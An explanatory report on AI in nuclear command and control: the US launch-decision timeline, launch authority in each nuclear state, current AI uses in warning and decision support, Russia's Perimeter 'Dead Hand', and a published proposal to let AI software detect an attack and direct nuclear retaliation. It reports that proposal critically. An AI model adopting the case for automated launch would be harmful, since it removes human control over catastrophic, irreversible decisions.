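# AI in Nuclear Command and Nuclear Energy: Human Control and the Rules Proposed Against Automated Launch

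## How is a decision to launch nuclear weapons made?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Each needs people, sensors, computers, communication links and procedures to detect an attack, let its leaders decide on nuclear use, and transmit or withhold the order. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives one estimate that the American version consists of roughly 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The US government expects to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034. This work is happening as artificial intelligence (AI) can sort sensor data, summarise reports and propose plans. Most governments say that a person must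 still decide on nuclear use. Regulators of nuclear power stations face a related question about how much can safely be left to software.

Nuclear command has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always fire when the legitimate leader orders it, even during a surprise attack, and they must never fire otherwise. Speed mostly helps with the first demand and checking with the second. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) call this conflict the "always/never" dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver.

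### One warning, minute by minute

The United States has the best-documented procedure. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, gives the most detailed public schedule of what would follow if Russia fired missiles at the United States from land, with times measured in minutes from the Russian launch.

About a minute after launch, American satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust. The data go immediately to warning teams at NORAD (the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command), Strategic Command in Nebraska (which runs the US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon. By minute 4, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America. Medium confidence is enough to bring in the president.

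Officers then spend up to five minutes setting up an emergency conference by telephone or video between the president and whichever advisers they can reach. Blair noted that in real events and exercises, some advisers fail to join in time, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the possible responses and their consequences, and recommend a response. The military prepares plans for these responses in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, a military aide carries a book of the plans in a satchel called the "football", and a president with more time could ask Strategic Command for other options.

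Ground radars detect the missiles only from about minute 10. Their confirmation matters because an American attack assessment requires "dual phenomenology", meaning evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, lists this as one of three checks on false alarms. The other two are the human analysts, who weigh the data against the international situation, and the conference. On Blair's schedule, though, the president hears the options before the radars have confirmed an attack.

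A president who decides to fire tells the Pentagon war room which plan to carry out. An officer there issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The war room turns the decision into a message of about 150 characters that contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the message with codes in their own safes. To launch land-based missiles, four officers in two separate capsules normally turn their keys together. Andreasen points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time* that nobody can recall a missile after launch.

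A missile from a submarine near the American coast leaves much less time. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair put its flight at 15 minutes, compared with 30 for a missile from Russian territory. No comparable public schedule exists for the shorter flight. Blair's steps add up to 15 minutes even without the president's seven minutes of deliberation, so, roughly speaking, the president would have no time to deliberate.

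| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight, same step lengths | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites see the launch | 1 | 1 | Detect |
| Warning teams assess it | by 4 | by 4 | Interpret |
| Officers convene the conference | 4–9 | 4–9 | Transmit the alert |
| Commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 | Advise |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | before 10, to be of any use | Detect, interpret |
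| President chooses | 10–17 | no time left | Decide |
| President authenticates, war room sends the order | 17–20 | 10–13 | Transmit |
| Crews verify the order and act on it | 20–22 | 13–15 | Transmit, verify |
| First American silo missiles leave | 22 | 15 | |
| Incoming warheads explode | 27–30 | 15 | |

The officers would presumably hurry, so the third column shows how little time there is and does not predict what would happen. Estimates of the president's time to decide vary even for the longer flight. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time warning teams need to rule out a false alarm and crews need to fire. These are all calculations, since no false warning has ever reached the point of a presidential decision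 to launch.

Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and other specialists, describe the president and advisers moving back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses. They object to the idea of a fixed sequence that ends in a launch, and treat a nuclear strike as one possible outcome, not the default. Their account seems right for most crises, but in the worst case they too expect the president to have "a limited number of minutes".

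### Launch on warning, and why submarines matter

The deadline in that schedule comes from choosing to fire before the incoming warheads land, an option called launch on warning. Blair (2020) explained in *Loose Cannons* that it depends on early detection of the attack, a quick presidential decision and rapid firing by the crews. American officials often use "launch under attack" for much the same option.

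The first American early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and the satellites of the early 1970s made launch on warning more practical, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In a history from 1968, Strategic Air Command already favoured launching on warning in response to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the silos first. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the option entered the main American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, over the objections of some insiders.

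The pressure to launch quickly comes almost entirely from land-based missiles, because their silos are in known locations and the missiles inside cannot be moved. Bombers can take off and wait. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so they can survive a first attack and retaliate, which is called a second strike. A president who relies on them can wait for the explosions, find out who fired and what they hit, and respond hours or days later. In Blair's schedule, the American submarines start firing only at minute 35, after the Russian warheads have landed.

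Submarines reduce the pressure to decide quickly but do not remove it, because their crews still need an order. An attack could kill the president or cut the links to the fleet, and Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who thought the command system fragile might feel pushed to act before it failed. They regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. Because of this threat, the United States pays for airborne command posts and aircraft that relay orders to submarines.

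Chambers and colleagues argue that even a country with good submarines should keep the option to launch on warning. The possibility of a fast reply makes Russia less sure of destroying the silo missiles on the ground, so a disarming first strike looks less attractive. They also stress that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Critics answer that the option could be used in error, and that the danger of acting on a false alarm outweighs what it adds to deterrence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that an immediate decision is needed only in exceptional cases, and that most scenarios leave time to involve several people. The two sides disagree less about the timetable than about how likely a massive surprise attack is and how much a president needs to prepare for it.

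### Who holds the authority

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command". Sources conflict on whether the defense secretary has to confirm that the order came from the president, but none of them gives the secretary a veto.

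Lewis and Tertrais distinguish between the legal authority to order a launch and the physical ability to carry it out in every nuclear-armed state. The president cannot fire anything alone. Almost all of these states say they require two people to act together at certain points, so an order involves many people, any of whom could in principle hesitate. At least one American submarine captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a justification before obeying a launch order in peacetime.

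Elsewhere the public record is thinner, and much of what follows rests on Lewis and Tertrais's survey from 2019.

- **Russia:** The president decides, but prepares the authorisation together with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Outsiders do not know whether either could block it.
- **Britain:** Only the prime minister can authorise use. Each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone.
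- **France:** The president decides, with no duty to consult anyone. The head of the president's military office reportedly authenticates the order.
- **China:** Authority belongs to the Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, probably has the last word.
- **India:** A political council chaired by the prime minister authorises use, and the final decision is the prime minister's.
- **Israel:** The prime minister probably needs at least one other authority, most likely the defence minister.
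- **North Korea:** The supreme leader decides.

Pakistan is harder to classify. Formally, a committee of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority. A constitutional amendment in late 2025 created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, who oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum. The prime minister fills the post on the army chief's recommendation, The Express Tribune reported. A commentary in Asia Times counters that the prime minister still chairs the command authority and that central control will not change. These accounts are compatible, since the committee may keep the formal power to decide while the army gains more say over the command system.

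The time available for a decision also depends on geography. The Independent estimates that a missile from the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad could reach London in about six minutes, far less than the half-hour the United States would have. However, Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so its prime minister would not have to decide whether to launch missiles from silos before incoming warheads could destroy them.

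### Where software could enter the chain

"Automation" here covers three different things. The oldest is the fixed rule, which a programmer writes in full, such as "raise the alarm only if a satellite and a radar both report a missile." Engineers can read such a rule and test it case by case, but it will fail in situations its author did not foresee.

In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples and it works out the patterns itself, which can include ones that no one would have thought to write down. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing software of this kind in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. The reliability of such software depends on the examples, and there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to learn from.

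Large language models are also built with machine learning, but they are trained on text and can do a much wider range of tasks. They answer questions, draft plans and, when connected to other tools, take actions. One could summarise intelligence reports for the conference or compare the options in the president's book. This range makes them harder to test than a filter with a single task.

Any of the three could do several jobs in the chain. Software can detect a launch, and today's semi-automated warning systems already help with that. It can interpret the signal, for instance by comparing a heat signature with those of known missiles or by spotting a faulty sensor. Agahi doubts that it can judge a threat, because that takes political and military context which the system may lack. It can also advise by setting out options and their likely effects, and it can transmit alerts and orders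 and check codes. People make mistakes in transmission too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

A machine makes the launch decision only when software takes the president's place and chooses whether to fire. Software that replaced the crews would still be carrying out a human order, but it would remove the people who might have questioned that order.

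Three phrases describe where the person stands.

- **Human in the loop:** The system cannot act until a person approves. Perimeter, a last-resort system built by the Soviet Union, is an example, since officers on duty still have to send the launch order.
- **Human on the loop:** The system acts by itself unless a person stops it. Lewis and Tertrais speculate that North Korea may have an arrangement like this, with a retaliatory strike that goes ahead unless someone countermands it.
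- **Human out of the loop:** The system acts and no person has to approve or is able to intervene. The Soviet idea of a fully automatic "Dead Hand" would have worked this way, but nobody put it into service.

These labels fit single steps better than whole systems. The same chain can have a fully automatic sensor at minute 1 and a president with sole authority at minute 10, so "a human in the loop" means little unless it is clear which step it refers to. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This version is broad, since "informing" plausibly covers the work of the analysts at minute 4.

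## Where is AI used in nuclear forces today?

Nearly all the public evidence comes from the United States and concerns software that helps people detect, analyse or plan. No nuclear-armed state has said that it lets machine learning decide on a launch. The public record is otherwise incomplete, because officials rarely name programs and often discuss systems they hope to build alongside those already in use.

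Automation in this field is decades old. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes SAGE, an American air-defence network of the 1950s whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. By the 1970s, software was detecting missile plumes in infrared satellite data. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that early-warning systems still use fixed rules to identify a launch, and a human operator then checks the result. Planners have preferred software whose reasoning they can predict and verify.

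Mishra and Reiner describe the newer AI in nuclear command as "narrow", meaning each program does one kind of job, such as monitoring, translation or operator training. They name few actual systems. The clearest example is Pathfinder, which NORAD uses to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators previously worked with separate systems and could miss things that showed up only when the data were combined. This description of Pathfinder comes from a 2021 news report. NORAD also assesses missile attacks, but that does not prove Pathfinder handles missile-warning data.

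### What American commanders have said

The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of its NC3 architecture. Much of the old equipment is analogue. Digital replacements will produce data that machine learning can use, so the designers of the new systems will probably decide much of AI's role, whether or not anyone announces a policy.

Official language about AI has changed quickly. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 did not mention AI directly. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI. He insisted AI must never make the decisions. He also complained about incompatible data formats, slow security approvals and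 staff who still entered data by hand, which suggests the command still had considerable work to do.

A month later Cotton gave a more concrete example, reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). If a president asked how to carry out a new idea, Cotton wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted quicker answers about the state of his own forces. In March 2025 he told Congress that Strategic Command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, and spoke of working toward adopting it in nuclear systems.

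In the command's March 2026 posture statement, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) cites both this statement and Cotton's 2024 speech as evidence that AI is entering nuclear operations.

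Correll's "integral" remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he tied it to a department-wide drive for an "AI-first" workforce and did not identify a nuclear system. Strategic Command also has work outside the launch chain, including military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, and some of what he called "integral" could be ordinary staff work. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 was continuing. In August 2026, Correll said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

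Other officials have named specific jobs for AI. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, as director of the centre that coordinates American NC3, told Inside Defense that AI would help move information between decision-makers, forces and weapons, but that algorithms would neither decide nor execute the mission. At a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to find the fastest and safest path for an order. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict equipment failures and spot trends in cyberattacks.

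| Job | What the public record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Fixed-rule software identifies and tracks missiles | In use for decades |
| Combining sensor data at NORAD | Pathfinder draws on more than 300 sensors | In use by 2021 |
| Analysing data at Strategic Command | Correll calls AI integral but names no system | In use by March 2026 |
| Removing false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman writes software for the Space Force | In development in 2024 |
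| Drafting options for leaders | Cotton describes decision-support tools | In development in 2024 |
| Defending NC3 against cyberattack | Scharre and Depp report continuing work | Under way in 2026 |
| Finding connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announces a project | Planned in 2026 |
| Predicting equipment failures | Mishra and Reiner list it as a present use, Rose as a possible one | Unclear |
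| Routing orders around damage or jamming | Neuman proposes it | Proposed in 2025 |
| Deciding whether to launch | Commanders reject it | No known plan |

Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, which he attributes to prudence and continuing ambivalence. That leaves individual offices a lot of room to adopt tools for the work around those points, and most entries in the table are tools of that kind.

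### The other nuclear-armed states

Russia and China have no comparable public record of speeches and testimony. Much of what Western readers hear about their military AI comes from American officers, who have an interest in stressing the competition. In a 2024 speech that also asked for continued investment and more recruits, Cotton said that adversaries were advancing in AI but that the United States was ahead and had to extend its lead. Correll warned in August 2026 that potential adversaries could use the most advanced AI for cyber operations, disinformation and targeting, which might "compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026). Neither man identified a Russian or Chinese nuclear system that uses AI.

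When War on the Rocks asked Scharre and Depp about other nuclear powers' progress, they first cited China's 2024 agreement with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar promises. These promises cover only the final decision, and there is little evidence about which programs the three countries use to sort warning data or help draft options. Russia's best-documented automation is still Perimeter, a Soviet-built last-resort system much older than modern machine learning.

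The most specific claim about India and Pakistan comes from Rhombus Power, an American company that sells predictive software to the US military. It says it helped calm a flare-up between the two countries by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is the company's account of its own success, repeated in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. If true, it shows that outsiders use AI to watch Pakistan's forces, but not whether either country uses AI in its own forces.

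This silence is not evidence of restraint. Any state with early-warning radars almost certainly uses software to process the returns, since operators could not sort raw signals quickly enough unaided. Outsiders can only guess whether Russia, China or any other state has added machine learning to that software.

### How AI reaches nuclear decisions indirectly

Commanders usually talk about AI inside NC3, but in his 2024 speech Cotton asked for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Even if a government kept machine learning out of every dedicated nuclear system, its president could still act on information that machine learning had shaped.

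AI most obviously enters nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis. Warning teams need to know whether the other side's submarines have left port or its leaders are moving to shelters, and analysts increasingly use AI to answer such questions. If a program summarises intercepts incorrectly or misses a satellite image, the teams will judge a warning using faulty information, and the officers on the conference call may not know that AI was involved. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout nuclear command "and beyond" could give leaders false confidence in their information.

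Adversaries can also manipulate the information that leaders receive. Correll said governments are experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns meant to sway official decisions as well as public opinion. Leaders would then have to judge an attack while unsure which reports were genuine.

AI used in conventional war could also lead to nuclear decisions. Agahi describes how the American military used AI during the 2026 war with Iran to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but if a nuclear-armed country were the target, rapid strikes on its radars, missile units or command posts could look like the start of an attempt to disarm it, even if the attacker had no such aim. Its leaders would then face a nuclear decision partly because the conventional campaign moved so quickly.

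The New Republic similarly argues that AI that predicts missile launches could tempt a government to strike first. Such "left of launch" operations use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop missiles before they leave the ground. The article cites a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus and an earlier report that the company tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government. It infers a link between this work and pre-emptive operations but does not document one. It also reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions the company's software made in 2023, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, but it is too low to justify starting a war.

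AI can also reach nuclear forces through equipment they share with conventional forces. The Pentagon is building a network called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, with AI to combine and analyse the data. An Air Force programme, the Advanced Battle Management System, has a similar purpose. Hays notes that the Pentagon network focuses on conventional operations and that the Air Force has not formally brought its programme into nuclear operations, but he considers the tools of both directly relevant to NC3. Where a satellite or data link serves both kinds of force, software installed for a conventional purpose could change what nuclear commanders see. The mixing is at least partly deliberate, since Cotton presented closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as an advantage of AI.

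The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* goes further, calling AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". It cites intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, but names no nuclear programme that uses AI in any of them. The indirect routes are plausible, and the conventional military use of AI in each is well documented, but how much AI-processed material reaches nuclear commanders is not public.

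### Commercial models and the missile question

Private companies now supply much of this technology. Claude, Anthropic's large language model, reached classified networks through partnerships with Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir. The US military used it to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. None of these uses involves a launch system, but intelligence and planning are the indirect routes just described.

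In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over the terms of use for Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". The dispute included a hypothetical question about a nuclear attack, and the two sides disagree about the answer.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Washington Post reported much the same reply,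 but to a question about a single intercontinental missile, at a meeting in January. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. The two reports may describe different conversations, or one may have the wrong date. Neither side's account can be confirmed because no transcript is public.

The hypothetical concerned shooting missiles down, not firing nuclear weapons back, and a defence official told the Post that no policy under consideration would let AI decide whether to retaliate. A mistaken interception would normally do far less harm than a mistaken retaliation. The case for machine speed is also strongest in missile defence. According to The Republic, Michael said on a podcast after the talks broke down that AI was necessary for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and imagined having 90 seconds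 to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, also says missile defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with faster and more manoeuvrable weapons.

Even so, missile defence and nuclear warning overlap. Both depend on first working out whether an object is a missile and where it is going, often with data from the same satellites and radars. An AI system that Golden Dome's operators came to trust for interception would be an obvious source of information for the officers who brief the president. It is less clear why that system would be a language model. Published accounts of the dispute do not explain what Claude would do in the few minutes before impact, and purpose-built tracking software seems a more natural choice.

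The quarrel also showed how much depends on private contracts. Albergotti quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over rules that Congress should set. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Officials said that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified systems. One supplier's restrictions are therefore a weak safeguard if its competitors will accept the work without them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees a further problem in that the people who build the most advanced models generally know little about nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators know little about advanced AI.

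### What AI support could improve

The extra time that supporters say AI could give leaders would be short in the worst case. On Blair's schedule for a Russian land-based attack, software that instantly made the warning teams' assessment would give the president at most ten minutes instead of seven. It could do little to shorten the time needed to convene the conference, and ground radars would still be unable to detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. Cotton's example of cutting hours to minutes applies to a slower crisis, in which a president asks for an option that is not already in the book of plans.

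The larger gain from AI would be earlier warning, before any launch. Correll argues that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them. A few days' notice of unusual missile movements would give a government time to find out more by calling the other side and checking with allies, or to put more bombers and submarines out of reach. Hays warns that predictive software might also suggest a pre-emptive strike faster than leaders could weigh the politics.

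The case for better sensor fusion (combining readings from many instruments) is stronger. Software can compare far more data than a shift of analysts, and according to Hays, developers are already exploring ways to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. Agahi adds that sensor fusion could reveal a faulty sensor, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But combining the data could weaken the American requirement for two independent sources. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single error in it could produce two confirmations that only appear independent. Keeping separate software for each until a person compares the results would preserve more of the check, but it would be slower.

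AI might also keep communications working. Hays suggests that it could detect jamming or a cyberattack, reroute messages faster than human operators, and estimate which forces had survived a strike. This would support restraint as well as retaliation, because a president who trusted the network to survive would feel less of the pressure to act early that Chambers and colleagues describe. Neuman, who wants AI to choose the route for orders, acknowledged at the TWZ event that if its input data are corrupted, operators may be unable to tell whether the output is sound.

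## Has any state automated nuclear retaliation, and why would it?

The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear retaliation. In 1985 it began operating Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear strike after an attack had killed Soviet leaders or cut them off from their forces. Western writers usually call it the "Dead Hand". On most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to send the order, but a retired Russian general now writes that the modernised version can send it without them.

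The Soviet Union wanted to make retaliation certain. Two American strategists want a similar system for the United States because they think warning times are becoming too short for a president to respond. An automated launch system could also help an aggressor by making people believe a nuclear threat that no sane leader would carry out.

### How Perimeter works

According to *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), an analysis by a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, Soviet forces planned from the early 1970s mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That plan fails if nobody is alive to give the order or if the order cannot reach the silos, and the command system has a way around both problems. Its steps are clearest when Podvig's analysis is read alongside *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with people who had designed and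 operated the system.

1. The early-warning system reports an attack, and the top leadership issues a "preliminary command". This fires nothing. It allows the command posts to transmit a launch order, and in Blair's account it contains part of the codes that otherwise stop lower ranks from launching.
2. The command posts wait for the leaders' launch order. If it comes, they pass it on.
3. If no order comes, the equipment checks whether contact with the leadership has gone and whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, mention radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
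4. If both things have happened, the officers in a reserve command post can send the launch order themselves.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order during a flight of about 30 minutes. Silo missiles that have survived the attack then launch automatically, without their crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

Step 3 requires both signs because either could mislead on its own. A failed radio link can look like the death of the leadership, but it does not set off radiation sensors. If a bomb has exploded but the leaders in Moscow can still communicate, they decide whether to retaliate.

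On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Blair later learned that the first had relayed a launch order by radio to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* gives much the same account of the test and dates the start of the system's combat duty to January 1985.

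The United States had arrangements with the same purpose but fewer technical devices. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Early B-52 bombers also carried a small automatic device that would detonate the bombs if the crew were incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

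### Where the accounts conflict

The sources agree on Perimeter's purpose but disagree about the role of the officers in step 4. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic, which suggests that the officers only carried out a procedure. Schwartz and Horowitz describe launch authority passing to an official in the bunker, who could presumably decide whether to launch. Podvig has long held that Perimeter proper is only the set of command rockets, which serve as a backup radio link and launch on a human order. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) quotes him as saying in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'".

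Blair and Podvig disagree partly over what the name refers to, since Blair was describing the whole chain and Podvig one link in it. But there were also proposals to remove the officers. According to The Insider, planners considered during the design phase letting the command rockets launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. They dropped the idea because they might not be able to stop the process. A Communist Party document from 1985 discusses another fully automatic scheme, which leaders would have switched on in advance during a crisis. Its author complained that the proposal was getting too little attention, so the scheme was evidently not in operation then.

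The best evidence on the other side comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on modernising a Russian command bunker after 2005. Podvig quotes him as writing that the upgraded system works "both in automated and in automatic mode". Machines prepare the order in both modes, but only the automated mode needs a person to send it. Podvig accepts the statement and adds that the capability already existed in the 1980s. This seems to conflict with his sentence from 2006, although the two are compatible if the automatic mode belongs to the command post and not to the rockets. Nobody has produced evidence that Russia has ever left the automatic mode switched on.

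Podvig also doubts that the choice of mode matters much at this point in the chain, since an officer deep in a mountain with orders to turn a key when a red light comes on does little that a wire between the light and the key couldn't do. Podvig worries more about the start of the chain, where software already helps to assess the warning data and people issue the preliminary command. If those people simply accept what the screen shows, their presence may not help.

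Podvig is probably right about the start of the chain, but he may be too quick to dismiss the officer with the key. He repeats a story from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, about a command centre that once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. An officer in an isolated bunker would lack the links to the outside world that those divisions still had, so he would find it harder to spot a mistake, but he could still hesitate.

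### Has Russia revived it?

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) describes a huge bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Reporters from the Danish outlet, the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian exile group, went through about 2.5 million Russian documents. They found purchases of some 20,000 tonnes of steel, at least 24 underground chambers, and a burst of construction that began in 2018 and peaked in 2020 and 2021. According to The Insider, a Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation.

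The construction is undisputed. Putin said in 2020 that an "absolutely secure" command post for the nuclear forces was nearly finished, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine* (2026). Podvig disputes the word "reactivated", saying that nobody ever switched the system off and that the bunker is one of many reserve command posts. A chronology on a poster found by the Dossier Center shows construction starting in 1982 and, in his reading, leaves no doubt that the site had been operating for some time.

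Military Review reports an interruption, with a modernised Perimeter entering service in December 1990 and leaving it in June 1995. Those dates may refer to one generation of command rockets and not to the whole system, but the source is thin and the question remains open. The evidence for more recent years is better. Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"* recalls that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed the system's existence in 2011. One of his predecessors later described it as improved and working. So Russia almost certainly has a working Perimeter today, in a bigger and newer bunker, and it has an automatic mode if Khalin is right. No published evidence suggests that it uses machine learning, and everything described so far could run on fixed rules.

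### A machine to calm the generals

In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knew that retaliation would happen anyway could wait to see whether a warning was real, as a president who relies on submarines can.

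The secrecy fits the insiders' account, though insiders tend to describe their own work kindly. Perimeter became an open secret only in 1993, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. A system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists, but it can still reassure its owner. American officials may have known more than the public did. Lowther and McGiffin, the two advocates of an American equivalent, say that once Washington learned of Perimeter, it signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly, which would mean the system also worked as a deterrent.

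The restraint works only if leaders wait for the explosions. Waiting is the most defensible feature of the design because radar can mistake something harmless for a missile, as several past false alarms have shown, but it is much harder to mistake anything for a nuclear explosion on one's own territory, particularly with three kinds of sensor.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that warning times are shrinking, and that the president may soon be unable to detect an attack, decide and send an order before the command system is destroyed. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut this to half an hour or less. Russia and China are now building weapons that are faster or harder to detect. A hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and a stealthy,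 low-flying cruise missile might not show up on radar in time for anyone to respond. An enemy who believed the president could not respond in time might risk a first strike.

The article describes three other options. The United States could build forces that can survive any attack, with missiles on trucks and trains, but this would mean accepting many American deaths before it replied. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could put its own fast missiles near Russian and Chinese borders, so that both sides would be equally frightened and more willing to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in all three. Their fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the software would detect the attack, choose the matching response and direct it.

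They are less sure of this than their title suggests. They concede that AI fails often, that it cannot learn nuclear war through repeated practice as a program learns the board game Go, and that even a fast system leaves the president very little time. They also say their main concern is that this time is shrinking, whichever solution the country picks.

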